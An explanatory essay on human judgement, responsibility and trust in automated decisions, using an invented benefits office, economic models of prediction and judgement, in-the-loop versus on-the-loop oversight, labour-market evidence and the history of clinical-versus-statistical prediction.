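# Human judgement, responsibility and trust in automated decisions, and where people should sit in them

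## What do judgement, responsibility and trust mean in an automated decision?

In an automated decision, a machine makes a decision about a person or an action, or recommends one so strongly that people usually accept it. Banks screen card payments in this way, courts consult scores that estimate the risk of reoffending, and public agencies sort applications for permits and benefits. The software ranges from simple checklists to AI models that learn from past cases. Human involvement also varies widely, from systems where a person signs every decision to systems where nobody looks at a case until somebody complains.

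When one official read the file, made the decision and signed the letter, there was little need to ask which of those acts required judgement or made the official responsible. Automation divides the work among machines and several people, which makes words like "judgement" and "responsible" ambiguous. The "responsible" person may be the one whose click caused a refusal, the one who has to explain it or the one who deserves blame for it, and these may be different people.

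### A missed deadline

A 2026 article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, describes a caseworker who used to read every request in full. Each request now reaches her with an AI recommendation, which she can accept in seconds. To override it, or replace it with a different decision, she has to stop, question the reasoning and stand behind her own answer. She gradually pays less attention to the supporting notes. One request comes from a person who was in hospital when the deadline passed. The system applies the policy correctly and recommends refusal, and she accepts, as she always does.

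Nothing malfunctioned in this case, but the caseworker, who had the authority to make an exception, no longer noticed when a claim called for one. Psychologists call a related habit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The case is best treated as a thought experiment, because the article's author acknowledges that the caseworker is imagined and gives no data to support the claim that the pattern is real. The author is also promoting a report, *The Light Workforce Paradox*, on how automation loads more responsibility onto fewer workers.

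Suppose she works in a benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month. An AI system recommends approving or refusing each claim, and 5% of its recommendations are wrong. These invented figures give 500 wrong recommendations a month. Some would refuse people who qualify, and others would pay people who don't.

A recommendation is "wrong" here if it breaks the office's own rules because the system misread a document or misapplied a condition. The hospital refusal followed those rules, so it counts among the 9,500 correct recommendations, and an auditor who compared the system's output with the rulebook would pass it. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% would cut monthly errors from 500 to 100 but would not change any refusal like this one.

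Augmentation means that the office's caseworkers make fewer errors when they see the machine's recommendations than caseworkers who don't see them. Synergy is harder to reach because the caseworkers and the machine together must make fewer errors than either would alone. The office would need fewer than the machine's 500 errors a month, and fewer than its staff would make unaided.

### The steps of a decision

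To help designers decide which human tasks to automate and how far, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) list four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A benefits decision also requires someone to decide how much each outcome matters, and the claimant can expect reasons and a chance to object.

| Step | In the hospital claim | Who does it in the invented office |
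|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Reading the form, the date and the supporting notes | The machine; the caseworker skims |
| Predicting | Estimating what the file leaves unknown, such as whether a document is genuine | The machine |
| Weighing outcomes | Comparing the harm of refusing a patient with the harm of loosening a deadline | The people who wrote the rule, in advance and for typical claims |
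| Choosing | Approving or refusing | The machine recommends; the caseworker accepts |
| Acting | Sending the letter, paying or withholding money | The machine, after her click |
| Explaining | Telling the claimant why | The caseworker, perhaps with a letter that the machine drafted |
| Hearing appeals | Looking at the claim again | Another official |

Machines can already do much of the work of gathering facts, predicting and acting. At the United Arab Emirates' labour ministry, according to Gulf News' *UAE labour market*, an AI system checks passports, contracts and photographs for work permits. It has cut the review of a transaction from about ten minutes to less than one and has processed more than 11 million transactions automatically. A second system predicts which firms may need an inspection, though inspectors still make the visits, about 212,000 of them in the first half of 2026.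 These official figures measure speed and volume, not error, but they show why offices automate. Cutting the review of a claim from ten minutes to one would reduce the invented office's reading time from about 1,670 hours a month to about 170. Once an office has hired only enough staff for one-minute reviews, it cannot easily return to ten-minute ones.

Many officials want to keep a person in charge of choosing. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi says governments should use AI to 'rewire' services* (2026), Najyb Al Maskari of the emirate's Department of Government Enablement describes workflows in which AI does everything up to the financial or organisational authorisation and people retain the final approval. The approver then depends on the facts and predictions the machine has assembled. The job also changes, because a caseworker who used to review claims now reviews recommendations. This fits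 the warning of Parasuraman and colleagues that automation alters human activity as well as replacing it.

### Judgement, narrow and wide

In ordinary use, judgement means working out what matters in a case and how much. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) use the word more narrowly in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. Unless the bank is certain whether the payment is honest, it must also know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer and how bad to let a thief through. Their term for finding out these payoffs, which takes time and effort, is judgement, though they note that the everyday word is broader. "Payoff judgement" is a clearer label for this narrower meaning.

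Two offices can have the same prediction about a claimant and reach different decisions because they weigh mistakes differently. Suppose the system puts the chance that the claimant qualifies at 30%. An office that considers wrongly refusing someone four times as bad as wrongly paying someone should pay whenever that chance is above 20%, so it pays. An office that considers the two mistakes equally bad should pay only when the chance is above 50%, so it refuses.

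Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb later added another skill, "opportunity judgment", in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. It is the ability to recognise where a process could be started or improved. A caseworker would show it if she noticed that late claims often come from hospital patients and proposed a new question on the form.

Philosophers have usually meant something wider by judgement, and Aristotle's version fits the hospital case closely. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that laws are written in general terms about matters where no general statement is right every time. The lawgiver knows this and writes for the majority of cases. When an exception arises, whoever is judging it should correct the rule as the lawgiver would have done if present. Aristotle compares this to the flexible lead ruler that masons on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of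 each stone. He attributes the need for correction to the variety of human affairs rather than to bad drafting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* quotes Kant's more modest definition of judgement as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule". An example is deciding whether the patient submitted the form by handing it to a nurse before the deadline. Kant argued that no further rule can finally settle such questions, because somebody would have to apply that rule too.

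An economist might reduce the wide sense to the narrow one by adding "claimant was in hospital" as a possible state of the world and assigning a payoff to refusing in that state, so that the machine can decide. This works only after someone has seen that being in hospital matters. The office could write that exception into its rules this month and next month receive a late claim from someone who was burying a parent. If it wrote "unless there is good cause" instead, every late claim would raise Kant's problem of deciding what falls under the phrase.

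Discretion also has a drawback, because two caseworkers may treat two patients differently, while a rigid deadline treats them alike. Under Aristotle's test, caseworkers must follow what the rule's maker would have wanted rather than their own feelings, which limits their discretion but doesn't remove the risk of unequal treatment. Neither definition proves that only people can exercise judgement. Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2019 that finding payoffs requires human understanding, but that may not hold for every later system. For example, a language model that reads the supporting notes could well flag the hospital stay.

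### Who is "responsible" for the refusal?

Anything that made a difference to an outcome is causally responsible for it. This includes the caseworker's click, the system's recommendation, the deadline and the manager who set the pace of work. A machine can be causally responsible in the same way that a storm can.

The duties that come with a role are narrower and exist before anything goes wrong. The caseworker's job may require her to read the notes, and the manager's job may require him to give her time to do so. He can fail in that duty even if no claimant is harmed.

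Answerability is the duty and ability to explain a decision to those it affects and to reconsider it. A clerk who can repeat the reasons in a refusal letter but cannot reopen the case meets only half of this definition. The National uses this sense of the term to answer the objection that an accurate system needs no person. A resident whose request is refused wants to know who decided and who can reconsider the decision, and a system's accuracy, however high, does not provide either answer.

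Blame is a verdict that someone acted wrongly and deserves resentment or a sanction. It usually depends on whether the person knew, or should have known, what was at stake and had a fair chance to act otherwise. If a claims reviewer's manager allows her only twenty seconds a claim, the case for blaming her is weaker. A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to warrant blame but no one meets the conditions for it.

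Legal liability means having to pay compensation or bear a penalty under the law, and it doesn't always depend on fault. An agency may owe the claimant money even when no employee deserves blame.

The article recommends that a named person should own the outcome of the most important decisions, however good the system becomes. This is a sensible way to make someone answerable, provided that person can change the result. But being answerable doesn't necessarily make her to blame when the result is bad. If an office puts her name on 10,000 decisions a month without giving her time to read them, the arrangement mostly provides someone to accuse.

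### Relying on a system and trusting an office

To rely on something, such as a bridge or a spell-checker, is to act on the expectation that it will work. Many philosophers reserve "trust" for cases where one party also expects another to honour a commitment. This is why a doctor who never opened a patient's chart has let the patient down, while a broken lift is only a disappointment.

In the benefits office, the caseworker relies on the AI system. The claimant may not know the system exists, and if he trusts anything, he trusts the office to treat his claim fairly. Her reliance can be statistically sensible even when his trust is misplaced, because the system can be right about the rules 95% of the time even if nobody considers why he was late.

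Researchers use the term "calibrated trust" for relying on a system as much as its actual reliability warrants. Despite the name, this is a standard for reliance, and it has to be set separately for each task. The caseworker has good reason to rely on the system to check dates, but none to rely on it to spot exceptions if it never checks for them. As for the claimant's trust, The National claims that people trust institutions when they can see who is responsible. That is plausible, but the article doesn't argue for it, and an office could make it completely clear who is responsible and still lose public trust by deciding badly.

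### In, on and over the loop

Engineers have long ranked automation on scales. PetroWiki, a technical reference for petroleum engineers, reproduces one with eight levels, from a person who does everything except the physical operation to a computer that does everything by itself. At the fifth level the computer carries out its chosen action if the human approves, and at the sixth it does so unless the human disapproves.

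Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that moving a person from in the loop to on the loop changes the kind of role they have, though it can look like one small step among several. A person in the loop must act before any decision takes effect. Their role is constitutive, because the process produces no decision without them. A person on the loop monitors a machine that proceeds by itself. Their role is corrective, because decisions are made by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

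The caseworker is in the loop if claims pile up while she is off sick, and on the loop if the letters go out anyway. The classification doesn't depend on how carefully she works, so a compulsory sign-off is still a gate even when she clicks without reading.

What a person on the loop can correct depends on when she acts. Baum and Laux call her role synchronous if she can step in before a decision takes effect, even when the office holds decisions overnight for batch review. Her role is asynchronous if she studies logs or audits afterwards and changes how the system treats future claims. It is anticipatory if she sets the system's limits in advance and revises them as results come in. "Human over the loop" covers much of the asynchronous and anticipatory work, in which people set the machine's aims and limits and review its results in bulk. They might find a cluster of refused hospital patients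 and rewrite the deadline rule, but the change would come too late for the claimant whose case exposed the problem. Appeals fit this scheme awkwardly because the official who hears one corrects an individual decision, but only after it has taken effect.

A person's role in an automated decision depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The same driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for rerouting, and able to affect emergency braking only by adjusting the settings beforehand. The benefits office could divide its decisions in a similar way through deferral, a rule by which the machine decides some cases and passes the others to people. The office might pay clear claims automatically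 and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker, who would be in the loop only for refusals.

None of these positions amounts to human oversight, which is deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Baum and Laux require an overseer to be systematically prepared for the job and able to do it, and they define the role as on the loop. A caseworker who must click "approve" 10,000 times is therefore not an overseer just because nothing happens without her, and a well-prepared monitor who can stop the system may protect claimants better. This argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often either arrangement catches errors. A caseworker who reads each file properly could also be an overseer, since Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but she would face a conflict between keeping the process running and standing back from it.

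A person's position in the process also doesn't determine how independently she thinks. Baum and Laux ask whether she could, in principle, have formed the same judgement without the system. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the evidence could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer overlay could not. The caseworker starts out more like the judge, but if she comes to know each claim only through the system's summary, she has no way to notice when it leaves out the hospital stay. Where the same person must both approve decisions and oversee the system, Baum and Laux suggest adding prompts that show where her view differs from an independent benchmark, and having someone outside the daily work review the pattern of results.

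## Does cheap prediction make human judgement worth more?

When a good becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and want more of the things they use with it. Cheaper flights, for example, raise demand for hotel rooms. Economists call such goods complements. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues treat recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. A decision also needs payoff judgement, which they assume only people can supply. If prediction and judgement are complements, cheaper prediction should make human judgement more valuable.

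Agrawal and colleagues compare machine prediction to the spreadsheet, which arrived in the late 1970s. The spreadsheet took over the recalculations that book-keepers had done by hand and made accountants and analysts far more productive. The gains did not necessarily go to the people who lost a task. Agrawal and colleagues raise the same issue about radiologists. A machine might estimate a two-in-three chance that a mass in a patient's liver is harmless, and somebody must then decide whether to operate or wait. That could be the radiologist, another doctor or a new kind of specialist.

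### The fraud threshold

Agrawal and colleagues describe the bank's choice about a doubtful card payment in words, but it can also be written as a formula. Let p be the probability of fraud, C the cost of refusing an honest customer and L the loss from approving a fraud. Refusing costs the bank (1 − p) × C on average, and approving costs p × L. The bank should therefore refuse when p is greater than C/(C + L).

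Suppose a fraud costs £380 and refusing an honest customer costs £20, mostly for a support call. The threshold is 20/400, or 5%. A manager then discovers that many refused customers stop using the card, and she raises her estimate of that second cost to £95. The threshold becomes 95/475, or 20%. The bank now approves a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, which it would have refused before, though the prediction is the same. At the new cost, refusing the payment would lose the bank £85.50 on average and approving it £38. A bank that kept the old figure would therefore lose an extra £47.50 on average on every such payment.

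With the same figures, prediction can make payoff judgement more valuable. If 1% of payments are fraudulent and the bank can't tell which, it approves everything, because 1% is below both thresholds. Finding out whether C is £20 or £95 would be a waste of effort. But suppose a system picks out a tenth of the payments, each with a 10% chance of fraud, and clears the rest. What the bank should do with that tenth now depends on C.

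But if the system became certain about every payment, the bank would approve the honest ones and refuse the fraudulent ones whatever C was. In this example, knowing C is worth nothing without prediction, something with fairly good prediction and nothing again with perfect prediction. In the hospital claim, though, a machine could establish beyond doubt that the claimant was in hospital, and whether the office should pay would still be an open question. Perfect prediction removes the need for payoff judgement only where people already know what to do given the facts.

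### When the two are complements

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* formally models the harder situation, in which the right action is unclear even when the facts are known. Suppose, for example, that a benefits office receives late claims, and each claimant is equally likely to have been ill or to have forgotten. The office can send a claim to a slow second review, which is worth 60 points in every case, or pay at once, which is worth 100 points if paying is right for that kind of claimant and nothing if it is wrong. Before anyone has thought about which kinds of claimant should be paid, there is a 50% chance that paying is right for ill claimants and, independently, a 50% chance that it is right for forgetful ones.

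Paying every claim blindly would average 50 points, so the office sends them all to review and averages 60. If it buys a perfect predictor of who was ill, it still averages 60, because it doesn't know whether illness excuses a late form. If it works out the right policy for both groups but can't tell the claimants apart, it pays at once only when paying is right for both, which has a one-in-four chance and raises the average to 70. With both prediction and judgement, the office pays at once whenever paying is right for the claimant's group, and the average rises to 80. Prediction alone therefore adds nothing, judgement alone adds 10 points, and the two together add 20.

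The analysis so far has ignored the time the office spends thinking. In the model, this delay reduces the value of whatever the office decides. The table shows the effect of different losses of value each time the office works out the policy for one group.

| Value lost in thinking about one group | Best average without prediction | Best average with prediction | What prediction adds |
|---|---|---|---|
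| None | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 6% | 63.5 | 75.2 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| 30% | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Prediction is slightly more valuable when thinking takes a little effort than when it takes none, because prediction lets the office consider only the group that the claimant belongs to. When thinking takes a lot of effort, the office doesn't do it, and prediction is useless. This helps to reconcile two statements in the paper. In the abstract, prediction and judgement are complements provided that judgement is not too difficult. In the formal result, they are complements up to a certain ease of judgement and substitutes beyond it, where making judgement easier lowers the value of prediction. Together, these statements imply that the two are complements in a middle range, where judgement is hard enough that prediction saves real effort and easy enough that people still exercise it.

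### Opportunities, payoffs and effort

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal and colleagues consider a worker who looks for something to improve in a piece of work, works on it and looks again, until she finds nothing. If she finds an opportunity with probability g each time she looks, and each one is worth M after costs, her expected total gain is gM/(1 − g). That is M for a worker with g = 0.5 and 4M for a worker with g = 0.8. A tool that raises M from £10 to £15 is therefore worth £5 to the first worker and £20 to the second, who is better at spotting opportunities.

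In this model, a better tool always makes opportunity judgement more valuable. But this result assumes that the tool does not change g. An AI system that detected by itself that late claims cluster around hospital stays would be doing some of the work that only the caseworker does in the model.

Payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do with correct facts, does not necessarily become more valuable, because people respond to a good tool by putting in less effort. Suppose a caseworker establishes the facts correctly in 80% of claims without help. If the tool raises that to 90% even though she works less hard, her payoff judgement is worth more than before. If she relaxes so much that her accuracy falls to 75%, her payoff judgement is worth less, although she may still prefer the tool because it saves her effort. The imagined caseworker who stopped reading the supporting notes could easily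 be in this position. The model does not determine how much real reviewers relax, so that has to be measured.

In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show that better prediction raises the return to some types of judgement and lowers the return to others. They also find that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions, so nobody may choose to pay for a person's judgement even when it is useful.

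### Judgement written down in advance

Once the bank has settled on £20 and £380, a programmer can put the 5% threshold into the software. The bank still depends on payoff judgement, but it makes that judgement once instead of at every purchase. Agrawal and colleagues describe automation as judgement encoded in a machine's behaviour. In their later paper, they cite fraud detection as an early success of automation because the judgement it needs is small and stable.

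They speculate about which decisions this leaves to people. Common situations are easy to automate because somebody already knows the best response. Very obscure situations are also easy to automate, because no one can predict them well enough to do better than a default, which a machine can apply. That leaves people the situations in between, which a machine can recognise but nobody has yet worked out how to handle. Better prediction adds to this middle group, but it also gives firms more human decisions to study, and some of these will turn out to follow a rule that a programmer can write down. The hospital claim would belong to the middle group until the office wrote an exception for it.

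In *Bicycles for the Mind*, automation is at a disadvantage because its judgement is fixed in advance and nobody can adjust it to the case. Suppose a worker has an 80% chance of spotting each opportunity for improvement (g = 0.8), and a gain one period later counts for 90% as much as a gain now. If each improvement were worth the same, an automated system nine-tenths as likely to spot each opportunity would produce only about 72% of her total value, because every missed opportunity also ends the chain of later ones. To match her, it would have to make each improvement about 40% more valuable, through lower costs or better execution. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools may even discourage full automation, because they also help the person the system has to outperform.

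The conclusion depends heavily on how the automated system is defined. In the model, the system's judgement can equal the person's but never exceed it, and better tools don't close the gap. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed fraud threshold but less obviously right for a language model that reads the whole file, and several writers have since disputed it.

### If judgement becomes cheap too

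In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026), a computing researcher at the University of Oulu, argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost when it ranks job applicants, drafts a diagnosis or certifies a compliance report. He thinks the things that have become scarce instead include claims that someone has verified, reliable records of where a claim came from, and legitimacy, the social authority to have a judgement accepted. He adds "integration capacity", the amount of delegated judgement that a community will tolerate before it stops treating an institution's decisions as authoritative. One way to measure it, he suggests, is to offer a human-only route and count how many people take it.

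In the benefits office, a carefully reasoned letter used to be evidence that a competent official had considered the claim, because writing one took competence and time. A machine can write 10,000 such letters a month, so the letter is much weaker evidence. This is true even if the machine's reasoning is poor. Lovén's larger claim is harder to assess, because his article is an opinion piece without data and the phrase "competent-looking" does not specify how much of this judgement is sound. A defender of Agrawal and colleagues could answer that sound judgement is as scarce as ever and has only become harder to recognise.

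In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the scarce resource is people's capacity to verify what machines do. They reject the "bicycle for the mind" model, in which judgement is left to people, because they expect systems that plan and act for themselves to take over that judgement. In their own model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, people can afford to check a smaller share of what machines produce.

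Suppose the benefits office has 500 hours a month for checking, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Its staff can check 3,000 claims, or 30% of the 10,000 that arrive. If a cheaper system lets the office take on 20,000 claims, the same staff can check only 15%. Catalini and colleagues think firms will often accept this drop in checking, because a firm keeps the gains from unchecked output while other people bear part of the harm. They also point out that the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

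The argument holds only if the cost of checking work falls more slowly than the cost of doing it. Using one AI system to check another could make checking cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. Hill (2026) takes the prospect of AI checking AI more seriously in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*. Jev is a model that the company TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026 to produce cheap classifications and scores for other software. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.

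Hill hypothesises that evaluation, or testing something against a criterion, could follow the same course. A firm that now checks a tenth of its transactions might check them all, and apply twenty criteria instead of three. He presents this as something to test, and he treats TypeSafe's figures on speed and cost as a vendor's claims. Human work could increase or decrease as a result. If an office checks 1,000 claims and refers 10% of them to a person, it refers 100. If it checks all 10,000 and refers only 3%, it refers 300.

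More checks don't necessarily bring more evidence. Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine advanced language models from seven model families judged the same language tasks. Their errors overlapped so much that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. This result applies only to those models and tasks, but it supports the worry about shared blind spots.

Hill also offers a way to reconcile the rival claims by separating prediction, evaluation, judgement about which considerations matter, and authorisation, which is the decision to commit an organisation to act. Their costs need not fall together. Ranking and certifying could become very cheap, as Lovén says, while choosing the right criteria remains expensive, as Agrawal and colleagues would expect. This resolves much of the dispute, but a substantive disagreement remains over whether AI will be able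 to work out what people value. Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it had almost no way to do so, and Catalini and colleagues expect that to change.

### Setting preferences and checking output

Much of the debate uses "judgement" for two kinds of work that require different abilities. Setting preferences means deciding how much each outcome matters, such as whether refusing an honest customer is as bad as losing £20 or £95. Checking output means finding out whether the machine got something right, such as whether a receipt is forged or a summary leaves out a hospital stay. Being excellent at spotting forged receipts gives an analyst no special authority to decide how many honest customers the bank should inconvenience, and the directors who do decide that may be bad at spotting forgeries.

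The benefits office can also set its deadline policy once and apply it to 10,000 claims or 20,000, but the work of checking grows with the number of claims unless the office samples them or automates the checks. The bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues describe is therefore mainly a shortage of checking. They recommend a "sandwich" in which people state what they want, machines carry it out and people verify the result. A firm could have plenty of people for the first step and far too few for the last.

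Prediction can also help set preferences. Part of the £95 is a factual estimate, because the bank can use its records to predict how many refused customers will close their accounts. The assumption that only people can find payoffs therefore seems too strong for a business that counts everything in money. Records are less help in deciding how much worse a wrongful refusal is for a claimant with no savings. A machine could infer an answer from past decisions, but it would repeat the weights earlier officials had used, and somebody would still have to decide whether those weights were acceptable.

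Hill makes a related distinction between applying criteria and choosing them. A perfectly consistent evaluator can apply a bad criterion to every case. He also notes that a confidence threshold, which determines whether software acts alone or refers a case to a person, gives practical power to whoever sets it. A director who moves the threshold may change more decisions than a reviewer does in a year.

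### What wages and hiring show so far

Official statistics don't measure judgement, so economists mostly use experience as a stand-in. They compare jobs by "exposure" to AI, meaning how much AI's abilities overlap with the job's tasks. If AI complements judgement, experienced workers in exposed jobs should do better than beginners in the same jobs. US data since 2022 broadly fit that pattern.

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a February 2026 analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis separates textbook knowledge from the tacit knowledge people gain through practice, and suggests that AI may replace the first and complement the second. According to *The New AI Reality* in the Dallas Express, he found that total US employment had grown by about 2.5% since autumn 2022 but had fallen slightly in the tenth of sectors most exposed to AI, while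 wages there continued to rise. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that simple automation should have reduced both employment and wages. He also reports that the wage premium for experience is rising in exposed occupations.

Average wages can mislead here because they can rise when lower-paid workers leave. A firm with five beginners on £30,000 and five experienced workers on £60,000 has an average wage of £45,000. If it loses two of the beginners, the average rises to £48,750, though nobody's pay has gone up. The return to experience is a better measure because it compares workers with different amounts of experience, but it can increase either because senior pay has gone up or because junior pay has fallen behind. Only the first would mean employers had started to pay more for experience.

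The employment evidence is clearest for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They find no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The 19% is relative to those peers, so if their employment had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 11%.

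Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also find that falls in employment are associated with AI exposure only among younger workers, and that any effect on overall unemployment is slight at most. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports similar findings on hiring from other researchers in the United States and Britain, with the effects beginning in 2022. That timing is a little hard to explain by generative AI, since ChatGPT was released only in November of that year.

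Job vacancies show a similar pattern, but some hiring plans do not. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reproduces figures from the job site Indeed showing that US entry-level postings fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose 14.7%. People with at least three years' experience sent 76% of the applications for entry-level jobs. The same paper also cites a spring 2026 survey in which the median US employer planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates, after planning a 2.4% cut the previous autumn. In a survey of firms in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 63% expected AI to have no effect on their entry-level hiring over the next two years, 31.3% expected it to reduce hiring, and 5.5% expected it to increase hiring. These are managers' expectations, and actual hiring may differ.

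*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), by contrast, finds slower wage growth in occupation groups more exposed to AI. But it also finds a significant negative relationship between exposure and wage growth in data for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI existed, so at least part of the pattern must have another cause. The fall in junior hiring might have other causes too. *The Capability Transfer* notes that the European Central Bank does not think existing evidence is enough to attribute weak youth employment to generative AI. The bank and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, attribute most of the weakness to a cooling economy and a long-running mismatch of skills.

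A study's results may depend on which measure of AI exposure it uses. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares six measures. The four most recent rate better-paid occupations as more exposed, while the two older ones don't show that pattern. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) adds that exposure shows only where AI overlaps with a job. An economist who reads a higher return to experience as proof that AI complements practical knowledge must make a further assumption about how the two combine in production. Agrawal and colleagues similarly object that lists of job tasks rarely mention judgement and so can't show whether its value is changing.

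Even solid evidence that experienced workers are gaining would not settle the scarcity debate, because the competing accounts are all consistent with junior vacancies falling while senior ones rise. Agrawal and colleagues could say that employers want payoff judgement, and Catalini and colleagues that employers want people who can check machines. Catalini and colleagues also predict the fall in junior hiring, and they worry about where future checkers will learn the work. Lovén would add that a lawyer's or doctor's fees can stay high simply because the law still requires a licensed person's signature. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude that people's move towards judgement and verification can be seen in experiments but barely, so far, in labour-market data.

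Workplace studies often find that AI helps the least experienced workers most. Newer and less productive call-centre workers, for instance, gained most from an AI assistant. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is an early stage, in which tools narrow the gaps in people's ability to carry out a task, and that tools will later widen the gaps between people with good and poor judgement. The explanation is plausible, but until somebody specifies when the later stage should begin, it is consistent with gaps that narrow or widen.

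The most direct evidence Agrawal and colleagues cite is an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen entrants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as a skill the tool replaced, and the other qualities as judgement it made more valuable. The experiment didn't measure judgement separately, so this is their interpretation rather than a finding. Debating is also quite different from setting a bank's fraud threshold or checking a refused claim.

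## Does human review make automated decisions more accurate?

Organisations often have a person review automated decisions to catch the machine's mistakes. But a reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so review improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. The oldest evidence comes from studies of people and statistical formulas working separately. Psychologists began these studies decades before computers made decisions, to find out which predicted better.

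### People against formulas

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Burgess. For each parolee, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left a sizable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for everyone.

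Extra information didn't necessarily make people's predictions more accurate. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude score and a school record. The counsellors saw both, along with several other test scores and an eight-page form, and then interviewed each student. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women but less accurate for men.

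Wittman's 1941 scale used 30 items to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for psychiatrists. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Yet many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character. The psychiatrists' observations were useful, but the scale combined them better than the psychiatrists did.

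When Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in 1954, he found that the clinicians did better in one and the formula did as well or better in the rest. He later accepted that the one exception should have counted as a tie, because its statistics were inflated. Four decades later, he and Grove reviewed 136 studies, counting a win only when the difference in accuracy was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% of forecasts being right. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and their training and experience made little difference to the results.

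Grove and Meehl count a tie in favour of the formula, because formulas usually cost less. On accuracy alone, clinicians did as well as or better than the formulas in just over half of the studies. Other reviews reach more cautious conclusions. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. In medical diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes from limited evidence that such rules rarely beat doctors' judgement. Missing fewer diagnoses generally meant ruling out disease in fewer people.

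Clinicians often replied that comparing the two methods was needless because they used both. Grove and Meehl answer that a dental school cannot both admit and reject the same applicant, so when the equation and the committee disagree, the school has to follow one of them. An override follows the person in such a disagreement, so its value depends on how often the person is right in the cases where they override.

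### The break-even rule

Take a yes-or-no decision, where reversing a wrong answer always produces the right one. Let e be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. Per decision, review removes c × e errors and adds f × (1 − e). It reduces the total only if

c × e > f × (1 − e).

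In the invented benefits office, the machine gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, so e is 5%. Suppose the caseworkers catch 30% of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct recommendations. They fix 150 errors and add 190, so the office ends up with 540 wrong decisions instead of 500. They are fifteen times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one, but they still add more errors than they fix because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one.

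The next table keeps the same caseworkers and changes the machine.

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review | Review helps only if f is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 160 | 1,560 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 200 | 207 | 0.03% |

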